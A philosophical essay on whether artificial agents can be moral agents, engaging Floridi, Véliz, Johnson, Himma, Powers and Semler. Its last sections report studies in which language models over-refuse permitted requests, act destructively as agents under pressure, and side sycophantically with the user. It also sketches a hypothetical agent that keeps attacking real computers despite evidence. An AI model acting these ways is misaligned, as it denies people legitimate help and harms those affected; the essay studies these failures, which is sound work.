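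According to the intentional objection, a moral agent must mean to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi calls intentional states "nice but unnecessary". He argues that nobody can be sure of access to another's mind, so the analysis should rest on what people can observe. In his view, whether the agent meant to act becomes relevant only when we ask if it is responsible. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could regard human beings as moral agents while describing them as "mere zombies" with no feelings or intentions. However, something can be necessary even if it is hard to detect. A murder differs from an accident even when no court can determine which took place. A consequentialist might also count the zombies as causes of good and harm without calling them moral agents.

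Floridi tries to discuss freedom without entering the debate about determinism. He says that artificial agents are not deterministic and that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. But a roulette wheel is also unpredictable, so his argument depends mostly on the word "chosen". The filter would have kept a message if the numbers in its memory had been different, but this doesn't answer the critic's question of whether that counts as choosing.

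Floridi thinks only the responsibility objection has real strength. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program: "You do not scold your iPhone apps". His critic concludes that programs are not moral agents, because calling something a moral agent is empty if nobody can hold it responsible. Floridi replies that there is more to moral discourse than assigning responsibility. Parents morally evaluate what their children do before the children are old enough to be responsible. Rescue dogs save lives, and people rightly see them as a source of good, although the dogs are only playing a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while doing his best to avoid both, so he was the source of the evil without being responsible for it.

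These cases are not equally relevant to a mail filter. Oedipus was an adult who acted for reasons, and ignorance excuses him. Children are on their way to becoming responsible, which is partly why parents correct them. The dog is the closest parallel, since it will never be responsible for anything. But the people it finds can be grateful, and its trainer can reward it, without thinking that it did what was morally right.

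### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi describes Oedipus as accountable but not responsible. In Floridi's sense, an agent is accountable for something good or evil if it is the source. To be responsible as well, it must have had the right intentional states. "Accountable" usually means that others can demand an explanation from someone. The filter is accountable for the lost biopsy result only in Floridi's sense.

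Floridi does not always keep to these definitions. He says that being accountable is necessary for being responsible, but also that the parents of an adult serial killer may be responsible for how he behaves without being accountable for it. The two statements are compatible only if the parents are responsible for something else, such as the way they brought him up. Floridi presumably means something similar when he says that engineers are responsible for how they design artificial agents even if they are not accountable for what the agents do.

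Floridi's practical reason for the distinction is that it can be very hard to find the person responsible for a program's mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that philosophers who discuss responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct and well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this picture. Teams write software, often from ready-made components of uncertain origin. Other people maintain it for years, and programs on the same machine can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. Floridi wants to be able to say that a program caused the harm, and to do something about it, without first finding someone to blame.

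Floridi and Sanders propose three ways to censure a program. People can monitor and modify it, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without keeping a copy. Antivirus software already has similar options, since it can repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. The reasons for censuring one copy of a program apply to every copy if they all behave the same way, but may not if each copy learns from its own user. A clinic in Leeds might have to delete its filter while a clinic in York keeps the same product, whose copy there has learned to work better.

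Floridi compares these measures, none of which is punishment, to building higher banks along a river to prevent a flood. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that people can take all three measures against things that are not agents. An engineer monitors, disconnects or scraps a faulty pump for the same reasons. Unlike a pump, the filter can change its behavior after installation, so someone has to keep checking it. That is a good reason to treat adaptable programs differently from pumps, but it doesn't require calling them moral agents.

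### Which level is the right one?

The philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that only a being with mental states can act, objects to levels of abstraction that leave out a machine's makers. Someone who sees only the mail going in and out of the filter does not see the company that designed it or the manager who accepted the 2 percent limit, so the filter looks like an independent source of harm.

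Floridi responds to the general worry that a machine's behavior can be traced to its designer. If that disqualified the machine as a moral agent, he says, neuroscience might one day show that human beings are not moral agents either. The parallel is imperfect because the filter's makers had plans for it and can answer for those plans, which is not true of the nurse's neurons. A closer parallel would be a nurse whose behavior somebody else had designed in detail, and many people would hesitate to hold her responsible.

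Floridi's own rule that levels serve purposes also supports Johnson. The clinic needs only the record of deleted messages, not the filter's history, to decide whether to leave the filter running over the weekend. But a patient who wants to know who should answer for her lost result needs a level that includes the makers. Floridi says the real issue is whether a critic can provide a better level, and Johnson has provided one for the patient's purpose.

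In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents. They also ask whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its original designer would no longer be responsible for it, which they think Floridi and Sanders did not explore deeply. Floridi later answered that making an artificial agent accountable does not relieve its creator of responsibility. This is reassuring but incomplete, because he also thinks it is outdated to assume that a human accountable for what software does can always be found. The clinic's designer knew that the filter would change as it learned, so she can at least be responsible for releasing it without adequate checks.

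Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, objects that Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold for moral agency and so give up the intuition that human beings have a special relation to morality. He agrees with them that nobody can inspect another's mind. But people treat one another as free and responsible because of how others appear to them, and he thinks they may ascribe "virtual" agency and responsibility to robots to the extent that the robots appear human. On this view, the nurse's zombie twin would qualify completely and the mail filter hardly at all. This matches how people react to machines better than Floridi and Sanders's criterion does, but it is a poor guide to where harm comes from, since a program with no face or voice can lose a biopsy result as easily as a talking robot can.

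### Facts or words

Véliz traces the problem to the attempt to identify moral agents without evaluating them. She argues that morality is entirely about evaluation, so identifying someone as the source of a moral action already treats her as a proper target of praise or blame. She quotes the 2004 paper's charge that its opponents confuse identification with evaluation. In the 2013 book, Floridi raises the same charge but rejects it as a mistaken first impression. He says his opponents equate the two deliberately, and that their error is to think that all moral guidance depends on responsibility.

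Véliz's argument moves too quickly from evaluating an agent to holding it responsible. If Steinbeck's Lennie does wrong without being to blame, people can evaluate what he does, and identify him as the one who did it, without holding him responsible. But Lennie has wants and some sense of having done wrong, and the filter has neither. Evaluating the filter is more like testing a car's brakes, which are also judged by whether they stay within a safety limit that people have set, and nobody thinks bad brakes are morally bad.

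Véliz and Floridi largely agree about the facts. Both would say that the filter can do harm, that blaming it would be absurd and that its makers may be responsible. They differ mainly over whether to call it a moral agent. Floridi uses the term broadly, to find sources of harm and correct them even when nobody is at fault, while Véliz uses it narrowly, to find out who has to answer for the harm. Confusion arises when someone shows that a machine is a moral agent in the broad sense and then draws conclusions that hold only in the narrow one. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) similarly argue in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* that a program that screens job applicants may have serious moral effects, but that this does not show that it understands justice or harm. They say one can acknowledge its moral role without granting it moral agency in the strict sense.

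Calling an algorithm a "moral agent" can still affect whom people blame. Véliz fears that the makers of algorithms will escape blame, while Floridi expects that people will stop holding someone responsible merely because they need a human culprit. Who is right depends on how courts, companies and the public would use the term, and neither offers evidence about that. Véliz's fear seems more plausible, because outside philosophy "moral agent" suggests someone who can take the blame. A plainer phrase such as "source of harm" would serve most of Floridi's purposes.

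In 2025 and 2026, Floridi described AI as agency without intelligence. This fits his earlier position, since he had already called artificial agents neither cognitively intelligent nor morally responsible in his 2013 book. But the recent description concerns agency in general, so someone could accept it and still deny that such agents are moral agents in any sense.

Floridi's view of responsibility is closer to Véliz's than the phrase "mindless morality" suggests. He says that HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable for its killings but could be to blame for them only if it had "a mental and intentional life". So he too thinks that moral agency in the strict sense requires a mind, and the filter is no counterexample to the sentience requirement. But he does not say whether that mental life must include feeling, which leaves open whether the nurse's zombie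 twin could be responsible.

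## Intention, freedom and conscious deliberation: Johnson and Himma

Floridi would blame HAL only if it had a mental life, but he does not say what that life would have to include. Two philosophers with more demanding views of moral agency are more specific. Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), requires a moral agent to form intentions that arise from its freedom. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), requires it to be conscious. Unlike Véliz, neither starts from pleasure and pain, so either could be right to exclude the care robot even if Véliz's premises about harm and valuing are false.

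### Five conditions for an action

Like Brey, Johnson explains an action by the mental states behind it, and she makes this the basis of what she calls the traditional account of moral agency. Behavior is an action, and so open to moral evaluation, if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state consisting of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which must be an "intending to act".
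2. There is an outward event: the agent does something, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a patient, a being that the agent can help or harm.

The last condition seems too strict for action in general, since someone who whistles alone in a field is acting even though the whistling affects nobody else. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) more plausibly treat the condition as a test of whether behavior matters morally.

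Johnson thinks computers can plausibly meet every condition except the one about the internal state. When the care robot withholds the morphine, for example, changes in its memory cause it to keep a drawer shut and sound an alarm. The alarm brings a nurse, and the patient lives. Johnson argues that a computer's states can be internal even though they are all physical, because brain states are physical too and we still distinguish them from the movements of arms and legs.

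Johnson denies, however, that a computer's internal states are mental. She regards talk of a computer's beliefs as a metaphor that stretches the word "mental" and blurs what moral agency is. This is hardly an argument, since such talk is metaphorical only if computers have no beliefs. But her case depends mostly on a further claim, that computers would lack an intending to act even if their states were mental.

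### John and Jack

Johnson explains the intending to act with a story about two men, John and Jack, who have exactly the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop and see a gun within reach. John picks up the gun and shoots at her. Jack does not form the intending to stop her, and he leaves the gun where it is.

According to Johnson, John's intending comes from his freedom in choosing to shoot. She admits that this makes human behavior "somewhat mysterious", but she thinks morality and accountability make sense only because human choice is non-deterministic. This means that earlier events and the laws of nature do not settle what a person will do.

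This is a controversial view of free will. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, points out that it assumes incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true. More specifically, it assumes libertarianism, which adds that determinism is false and that people do act freely. Compatibilists think a person can act freely even if determinism is true, for example if she does what she wants for her own reasons and nobody forces her. Tollon notes that several accounts of autonomy avoid these metaphysical questions, such as those that define it as acting in accordance with one's aims, or without coercion or manipulation.

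A compatibilist can accept the events of the story but reject Johnson's explanation of them. John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires, but they may differ in other ways. Perhaps John is rash and Jack is timid, or Jack is still making up his mind. The story does show that an intention is more than a belief and a desire, since a man can want to stop Mary, believe that a gun would do it, and still not have decided to use one. But people could make decisions in a deterministic world too.

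If the men are instead alike in every respect until the moment of choice, including their characters and brain states, then nothing about John explains why he formed the intending and Jack did not. Critics of libertarianism say the difference is luck, and it is hard to see how luck could make John more responsible for the shooting. Calling the choice mysterious does not answer this objection, though libertarians have offered replies that might.

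If an intention is the state of having settled on a plan, a machine might have one. Two care robots, for example, might have the same records and goals, and both be choosing between alerting a nurse and telephoning the doctor. One robot settles on the nurse. It stops comparing, goes to look for her, and tries the next ward when it finds nobody at the desk. The other robot has not settled yet. They differ in much the same way as John and Jack, and the difference requires no special freedom. A critic could still deny that the first robot's plan is a mental state, but would need a different argument from Johnson's.

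Johnson considers the suggestion that some computers are also non-deterministic, because programs that learn can behave in ways their programmers do not understand. She does not object that behavior can be hard to understand and still be determined. She first answers that such computers are not free in the way human beings are. She then says, more cautiously, that people and computers have different kinds of bodies, and that we have "no way of knowing" whether their behavior is non-deterministic in the same morally relevant way. Yet she concludes that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. If we cannot know whether a machine is free in the right way, we should suspend judgment. Behdadi and Munthe add that if human choice has some mysterious ingredient, engineers might be able to build machines that have it too.

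This kind of freedom also has no obvious connection with feeling. If the nurse is free because certain events in her brain are undetermined, her zombie twin, a physical duplicate, has the same kind of events in her brain. Johnson also speaks of a "noumenal realm", Kant's term for reality as it is apart from how it appears to us. If the nurse's freedom belongs there, nobody can say whether her twin shares it. Semler lists Johnson among the philosophers who seem to presuppose that moral agents are conscious, but the argument about John and Jack does not show that they must be.

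### Designer, artifact and user

Johnson denies that computers are moral agents, but she does not think they are morally neutral. In her view, they do not intend to act, but they do have intentionality, meaning that they are directed at something. Designers give computers this intentionality by building them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A search engine, for example, is directed at finding pages that match a user's words, even though no programmer specified every result. A stick also behaves predictably when someone throws it, but nobody designed it to. Johnson therefore calls computers "moral entities", closer to moral agents than natural objects are.

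Whenever a person uses a computer, three kinds of intentionality are at work: the designer's, the computer's and the user's. Johnson calls this a triad and wants moral evaluation to cover all three. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried the mine meant to kill that child, and no one was operating it when it exploded. But their intentions still explain why it was there and why it went off, because the designer built it to explode under pressure and the soldiers chose the field. This makes the mine different from a natural hazard such as a sinkhole.

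Johnson then describes a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one it finds. The program reports back to its user and learns which techniques work best on which machines, so that eventually neither the user nor the designer knows exactly how it gets in. She thinks this makes no moral difference, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn" and the people who made and launched it took a risk with consequences they could not foresee.

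This account explains convincingly who should answer for the damage, but it is less convincing as an argument that the program is not an agent. The soldiers who laid the mine were following orders, and their general's intentions help explain where they put it, but they were still acting, even though they acted with the general. The landmine is not an agent, because it has only a pressure switch and no beliefs or plans, and this would be just as true if nobody had made it.

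Behdadi and Munthe use the name "independence argument" for the more general idea that something designed by a moral agent cannot be the real source of what it does. But a thing's origin seems to be the wrong test. If engineers assembled an exact copy of the nurse, atom by atom, the copy would be an artifact, but she could presumably decide to stop an overdose, unless the engineers had also chosen her decisions in advance. The worm program falls somewhere in between, because its designer chose what it should do but left the program to work out how.

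Johnson also has a practical reason for her view. She thinks it is dangerous to call computers independent moral agents, because people may then stop paying attention to the designers and come to see technology as something nobody controls. The danger is real, but we can avoid it without denying that machines act, just as a court can hold a general responsible for an order while accepting that his soldiers acted too.

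### Powers's reply from action theory

Johnson took the main elements of the traditional account from earlier work with Thomas Powers, who later used much the same theory to reach the opposite conclusion. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, who explained an action by the agent's reason for it. A reason combines a favorable attitude toward a certain kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. Smith may embrace Jones, for example, because he wants to seem warm and believes that an embrace will make him seem so. Like Johnson, Powers says that an agent must also have an intending. But he does not require the intending to come from an undetermined choice, only that the agent's own intentional states cause what it does.

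Powers imagines a computer that kills Jones. It represents Jones as standing at certain coordinates and as someone to be killed, and these states cause it to use lethal force. Powers thinks we would be tempted to say that the computer was a moral agent. We would not say so if an electrical surge had flipped its circuits, just as we would probably not blame a person who tripped, struck Jones and killed him by accident.

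One objection is that these representations belong to the programmer. Powers replies by distinguishing external from internal intentional states. External states, such as those in a map or a printed sentence, get their meaning from people. Internal states have meaning for the agent that has them. Early computers had only external states, but Powers thinks later ones could also have internal states. He asks what evidence anyone could have that a computer's states mean nothing to it. We do not observe other people's reasons either. A brain scan may help explain a man's strange behavior, but it does not show his reasons for it.

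On its own, this argument would also apply to a landmine, since nobody can prove that pressure means nothing to it. We need some positive reason to credit a machine with internal states. Powers mentions a possible reason from the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that a thing's intentionality is its own only if it can think about things such as its own thoughts or the difference between truth and error. The care robot comes closer to this than the landmine, because it treats the doctor's order as possibly mistaken and checks it. A skeptic could say that its makers also supplied the meaning of "mistaken".

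Powers answers the worry about makers much as Véliz does when she says that genes and culture program people too. In a passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, he compares a child's DNA to hardware and software, and its upbringing to instructions from outside. If reasons that came from outside sources could not be a being's own, no child could grow up to be an agent.

Powers makes a good case that a computer could act for reasons, but he requires too little for an agent to count as a moral agent. He says something is a moral agent if it acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. A cat that torments a mouse would probably qualify, and so would a toddler who bites his brother to get a toy. Yet Powers says it would be "very strange" to call small children moral agents. A moral agent in the strict sense must be able to act for moral reasons, and his definition does not require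 this.

### Himma's argument for consciousness

Himma sets out what he takes to be the standard account of moral agency. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote his definition of a moral agent as one that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases. Unlike Johnson, Himma does not think it matters whether somebody made the agent. He distinguishes natural from artificial agents but, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, allows that a clone could be both.

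Himma's account also requires less freedom than Johnson's. He holds that to choose freely, a person must at least be the direct cause of their own behavior. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next, and a compatibilist would agree.

To know right from wrong, a moral agent needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and it must grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also be able to notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle in clear cases, such as recognizing that a rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person.

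This account does not mention consciousness, as Himma points out. He describes free choice and moral knowledge as jointly sufficient for moral agency, so consciousness can be necessary only if a being needs it in order to have them. He thinks this is so, but he supports some steps of the argument better than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Moral agents are accountable for what they do | Argued: this is what the term means, as standard reference works confirm |
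| Accountability requires free choice | Argued: the drugged man did not choose what he did |
| Accountability requires knowing right from wrong | Argued: we do not punish people whose psychosis keeps them from understanding the moral character of what they do |
| Free choice and moral knowledge require consciousness | Intuition: he finds it reasonable to think so |
| Only conscious beings can be accountable | Mostly intuition: praising or censuring anything else "seems irrational", because only conscious beings can feel pride or shame |

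The nurse's zombie twin casts doubt on the claim that free choice and moral knowledge require consciousness. Nobody has drugged her, and she causes her own behavior as directly as the nurse does. She applies moral rules to clear cases just as reliably, and considerations for and against an act affect her decisions in the same way. Behdadi and Munthe make a similar point about practical rationality. They describe the abilities to set goals, collect facts, weigh them and act on the result as dispositions, which they think stock-trading systems and AlphaGo may have within their narrow fields. Himma could reply that deliberation is a conscious experience and that the twin only functions as if she were deliberating. But that makes consciousness part of the meaning of "deliberation", and he would still have to show that moral agency requires deliberation in this sense.

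Himma's point about accountability does not depend on these capacities. If moral agents are accountable, and only conscious beings can be accountable, then moral agents must be conscious, whatever deliberation involves. The argument is valid, but whether its second premise is true depends partly on what praise and punishment are for.

Himma's reason for that premise supports the sentience requirement, which is stronger than the consciousness requirement he defends. Pride feels good and shame feels bad, so a conscious creature that experienced only shapes and tones could feel neither. If we cannot hold something accountable unless it can feel pride or shame, we cannot hold this creature accountable. To defend only the consciousness requirement, Himma would need a reason that applies equally to experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

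### How could we tell?

If Himma is right, we cannot know whether a machine is a moral agent until we know whether it is conscious. According to Behdadi and Munthe, he thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and similar enough to an ordinary human being. But it is hard to see how anyone could check. The nurse knows directly that she is conscious, and she assumes that her colleagues are too, because they behave as she does and have the same kind of body. The care robot behaves somewhat like her but is made quite differently, so the comparison is much weaker evidence that it is conscious.

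Behdadi and Munthe describe one response, proposed by Johansson, which is to treat anything that shows the usual behavioral signs of mental states as if it had them. They also suggest that if it is important to get good results from how we ascribe moral agency, we should take the precaution of including some things that are not moral agents rather than excluding some that are.

Such a precaution makes more sense for moral patients, because wrongly excluding a being that can suffer may leave it to suffer. With moral agents, wrongly including something can also hurt people. If a hospital holds an unconscious robot responsible for an overdose, the patient's family may find that nobody else has to answer for it, the kind of outcome Johnson fears. Because consciousness is hard to detect, the hospital could not use Himma's requirement to decide what to do about the robot, though this doesn't show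 that the requirement is false.

### Do beliefs and intentions require experience?

Johnson and Himma both say that an agent must have intentional states such as beliefs. If only conscious beings can have such states, moral agency requires consciousness, whatever we think about freedom or shame. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) notes that beliefs and desires require consciousness on some views of the mind but not on others.

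Semler cites Friedman and Kahn, who argued in 1992 that intentionality requires experiencing psychological states. The strongest version of this view, often called the phenomenal intentionality theory, holds that all intentionality derives from experience. The word "Switzerland" is about a country only because people use it that way, and the states inside a computer seem to be about things for a similar reason. But people cannot get all their meanings from other interpreters, or the explanation would never end. Experience seems able to end it, because when the nurse sees a warning light, her experience presents the light to her without needing an interpreter. On this theory, even the beliefs she does not feel are about things only because of their connections with her experiences.

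Semler's everyday cases, such as the unfelt belief of the woman who takes her passport to Zurich, count against this. Semler adds that the leading theories of belief do not mention feeling. Depending on the theory, a belief is an inner representation, a pattern of behavior that others can interpret, or a state with the right causes and effects.

Semler's example of desire is Thea, who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. There need not be anything it is like for her to want it. She wants to write because she wants to share her knowledge, and Semler thinks this desire may be unfelt too. Some theories connect desire with pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire, since causes are distinct from their effects. This objection works against a theory that appeals to the pleasure of getting what one wants,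 but less well against one that appeals to the pleasure of looking forward to it.

Intentions are the easiest case. When someone intends to raise her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention itself does not feel like anything. If intending means having a plan, as the philosopher Michael Bratman holds, it has more to do with working out means to an end than with experience.

But Thea and Ambre are conscious, so their unfelt states do not refute the phenomenal intentionality theory. Thea's desire for a marker might be about a marker only because Thea is conscious, just as the moon shines when the sun is out of sight but would not shine without the sun.

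Powers tries to settle the question with the example of a book, which has meaningful contents and is not conscious. But by his own distinction, a book has only external intentionality, which it gets from people. The example does not show that something without consciousness could have internal intentionality, the kind he says a moral agent needs.

The phenomenal intentionality theory has its own difficulty. Morphine and salt water are both clear liquids, and the nurse may have the same experience when she looks at a vial of either. So her experience of the liquid cannot be what makes her thought a thought about morphine. More plausibly, it is about morphine because labels, the pharmacy and her training connect it to the drug. Her zombie twin's state has the same connections. The twin goes to the right cabinet, notices when she has picked up the wrong vial, and puts it back. A defender of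 the theory can reply that experience must still provide some foundation, but she then has to explain what it adds to these connections. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that the twin has beliefs and intentions, though nobody has proved it.

### Conscious and free, but without pleasure or pain

Even if the phenomenal intentionality theory were true, it would support only the consciousness requirement. The creature that experiences shapes and tones could have beliefs about a triangle, and perhaps intend to keep looking at it. If its choices were also undetermined, it could meet all of Johnson's requirements for an agent's internal state. If it could learn and apply moral rules, it would also meet Himma's stated conditions. Yet it would never feel pleasure or pain, so Véliz would deny that it was a moral agent.

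The same is true of a future care robot with undetermined choices and neutral experiences. It might see the tenfold dose on its screen, recall the rule against harming patients and freely decide to keep the drawer shut. Véliz would say that the robot still does not care whether the patient lives, and so has no moral reason of its own to save him.

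## Responding to reasons and judging one's own goals

Semler divides the capacity to respond to moral reasons into three parts. An agent must notice the features of a situation that matter morally. It must take these features as reasons, treating each as, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favor" of some action. It must also have what Semler calls regulative control, meaning that it changes course when the reasons change and would have acted differently if they had been different.

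In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower path and injure nobody. He might notice that the injury is morally relevant without counting it against the quick path. Conversely, someone may know that causing pain is wrong but be unable to tell from a face that someone is in pain. Regulative control differs from both of these capacities, and a woman dividing money between two people has it if she would divide it differently on learning that one had stolen from the other.

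Semler argues that none of this requires experience. People can see that someone is in pain, work it out, or hear about it from someone else. Semler thinks it matters only that they get the information, not how.

### The robot and the groceries

Véliz describes a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She says the struggle is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason. Part of her point is that the robot does not know how sore arms feel. But reasons also differ from instructions in a way that does not depend on knowing how soreness feels, as a comparison of three robots that make the same offer can show.

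The first robot has an instruction to offer help to anyone carrying more than ten kilos. The second approaches shoppers because its owner wants people to see the advertisement on its chest, so it acts in line with a good reason only by luck. The third offers help because the bags are a strain for the shopper and would be no trouble for the robot. If the shopper is an athlete who carries heavy bags as training, and says so, the first robot still offers, and so does the second if there are people around, but the third leaves her alone.

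An agent can follow an instruction and still act for a reason. A nurse usually gives the dose the doctor ordered, and she has a good reason to, because doctors usually know best. She shows that she is responding to reasons by refusing when the order no longer serves its purpose, such as when it calls for ten times too much morphine.

In 2021 Véliz claimed that nobody can persuade an algorithm, that an algorithm cannot judge whether the goal its makers gave it is a good one, and that it cannot refuse to pursue that goal. All three claims were true of the software that found customers for for-profit colleges. But anyone can test whether they hold for the leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026, which are large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in words) and agents built on them that can also run commands and use other software.

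### Moral concepts in new cases

To judge a goal or weigh an argument, a system first has to recognize what is morally at stake in a new case. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tested this with MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should consider. Chiu and colleagues created MoReBench in 2025 and asked models for open-ended analyses, but even the best models missed much of what was on the checklists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked each model to write its own checklists for 100 dilemmas, as the philosophers had, and another model judged how much of the philosophers' checklists these covered.

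| Model | Score for its open-ended analysis | Score for its own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |

On another set of 100 dilemmas, checklists from 11 models contained 5,748 considerations missing from the philosophers' checklists, which contained 2,542 missing from the models'.

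This is good evidence that models can identify morally relevant features, the first of Semler's three parts, but weaker evidence for the other two. The last four models in the table are small, and their open-ended analyses are much worse than those of the first three, yet their checklists are nearly as good. Perhaps they know more than their analyses show, as Zhu and Lazar think. But a long list of general considerations would also cover much of what a philosopher wrote, and writing such a list does not require weighing anything.

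There is also some evidence that the reasons a model gives do not always determine what it does. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examines how 13 models justify their choices in moral dilemmas. Nearly all the justifications belonged to the top two stages of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, where people appeal to principles such as human dignity and universal rights. Some of the models gave these justifications for choices typical of much lower stages. If the care robot were like that, the nurse would learn little about why it withheld the morphine from what it told her about consent and risk.

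### Changing a model's mind

Véliz's first claim, that people can program an algorithm but not persuade it, is no longer true as she stated it. When a user types an argument, a language model may change its answer even though nobody has changed its program. But the third robot in the grocery shop also ignored things that were not reasons, and language models are much worse at ignoring such things.

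*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tests whether incidental details affect a model's moral judgments. Zhu and Lazar report that irrelevant emotional material could shift judgments by more than 30 percent, even when the right answer was fairly clear. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) keeps a moral conflict the same but varies how someone tells it. The four models' judgments were mostly stable under superficial changes but depended heavily on whose point of view the story took.

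*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures something similar. On one benchmark, a model was given each story from both people's perspectives, and 45.3 percent of the time it sided with whoever was telling it in both versions. The researchers then trained the model on moral argument, using its own ratings as the reward. It became more decisive, but it still took both sides 44.0 percent of the time, and it accepted a user's slanted description of a case more often (7.5 percent, up from 5.2). This is a failure to respond to reasons, because the fact that someone is telling the story is no reason to think they are right.

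This kind of influence affects people too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* cites experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that the order and wording of questions also affect people's moral judgments, and that nobody has settled whether the effects are larger in models. It is also not always obvious what counts as irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists closeness to the people involved among the factors that change human verdicts, and many would say that closeness should change them.

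Resistance to persuasion is also hard to interpret. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that larger models, and models that reason at length before answering, are harder to persuade. That would be an improvement only if they were rejecting bad arguments rather than all arguments. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a control in which some models see only a reminder of their earlier answer, while others also see an argument against it. This lets the researchers separate the effect of the argument from that of being asked again. But the arguments are one or two sentences that another model wrote for whatever position the experiment required. To find out whether models respond to reasons, researchers would also have to compare good and bad arguments for the same conclusion.

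### Judging a rule and refusing a task

Leading models routinely refuse to help with weapons or fraud, which the college-recruiting software could never have done. But it is hard to tell whether they refuse for moral reasons.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied this with 1,290 short requests for help in getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair. In the other cases the rule did not deserve obedience, because the authority behind it was illegitimate, its content was unjust or absurd, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. One request, for example, came from a journalist under an authoritarian censor. The researchers removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, then collected answers from 18 model versions in seven families.

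The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to get around rules that did not deserve to be obeyed, including requests that raised no separate safety concern. Yet in 57.5 percent of cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule. In Semler's terms, they often noticed the relevant feature, and perhaps took it as a reason, but it did not change what they did.

Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are largely disconnected from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. One could defend some of these refusals, since a model cannot check the user's story. A cautious librarian might also weigh the reasons and decline to help someone break a rule she agrees is silly. But it would be odd for someone who was weighing reasons to refuse so often in cases where the injustice was meant to be obvious.

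Engineers can also build agents that abandon a task on moral grounds. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026) compare an agent that always pursues its assigned task with four that may deviate from it. One looks for the best outcome, one enforces norms, one combines these approaches, and the last, called dutiful, also tries to keep its commitment to the original task. The last two share the same moral foundations but behaved quite differently, because only the dutiful agent treats an assignment as something like a promise.

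These agents can refuse a task, contrary to Véliz's third claim, but they do little to refute her second. Their designers decided in advance which obligations could override an assignment, and the agents cannot question whether those are the right ones. A language model comes closer to judging its own goals, because it can discuss whether almost any goal is worth pursuing, including those its developers gave it. But there is little evidence that its conclusions would lead it to give up a goal.

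### From judgment to conduct

Most of these studies test models' judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gap between what models judge right and what they do, which widens sharply when they work as agents. In stress tests set in fictional companies, models that scored well on moral judgment sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or someone pressured them.

A hypothetical case shows how such a failure bears on Semler's third part. In a security test, an agent has to break into several computers. The testers tell it that everything is a simulation, but a configuration mistake has directed it to a real company's computers. The agent finds signs that its surroundings are real, such as new messages from customers, but discounts them and continues the task.

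The agent has some excuse, since its testers misled it. A soldier who believes he is on an exercise may also fire at a real person. But if he sees real blood and keeps firing because his orders say it is an exercise, he is ignoring evidence that should stop him. Similarly, the agent has the evidence but gives it too little weight, so regulative control fails when it matters most.

A single failure of this kind would not show that a system cannot respond to reasons. We call people reckless because they could have paid attention and did not. A pattern of failures is better evidence, especially if irrelevant details affect the system more than good reasons do. Judging by the studies so far, current models seem to respond to moral reasons unevenly. They are good at noticing these reasons, less good at weighing them, and unreliable at acting on them.

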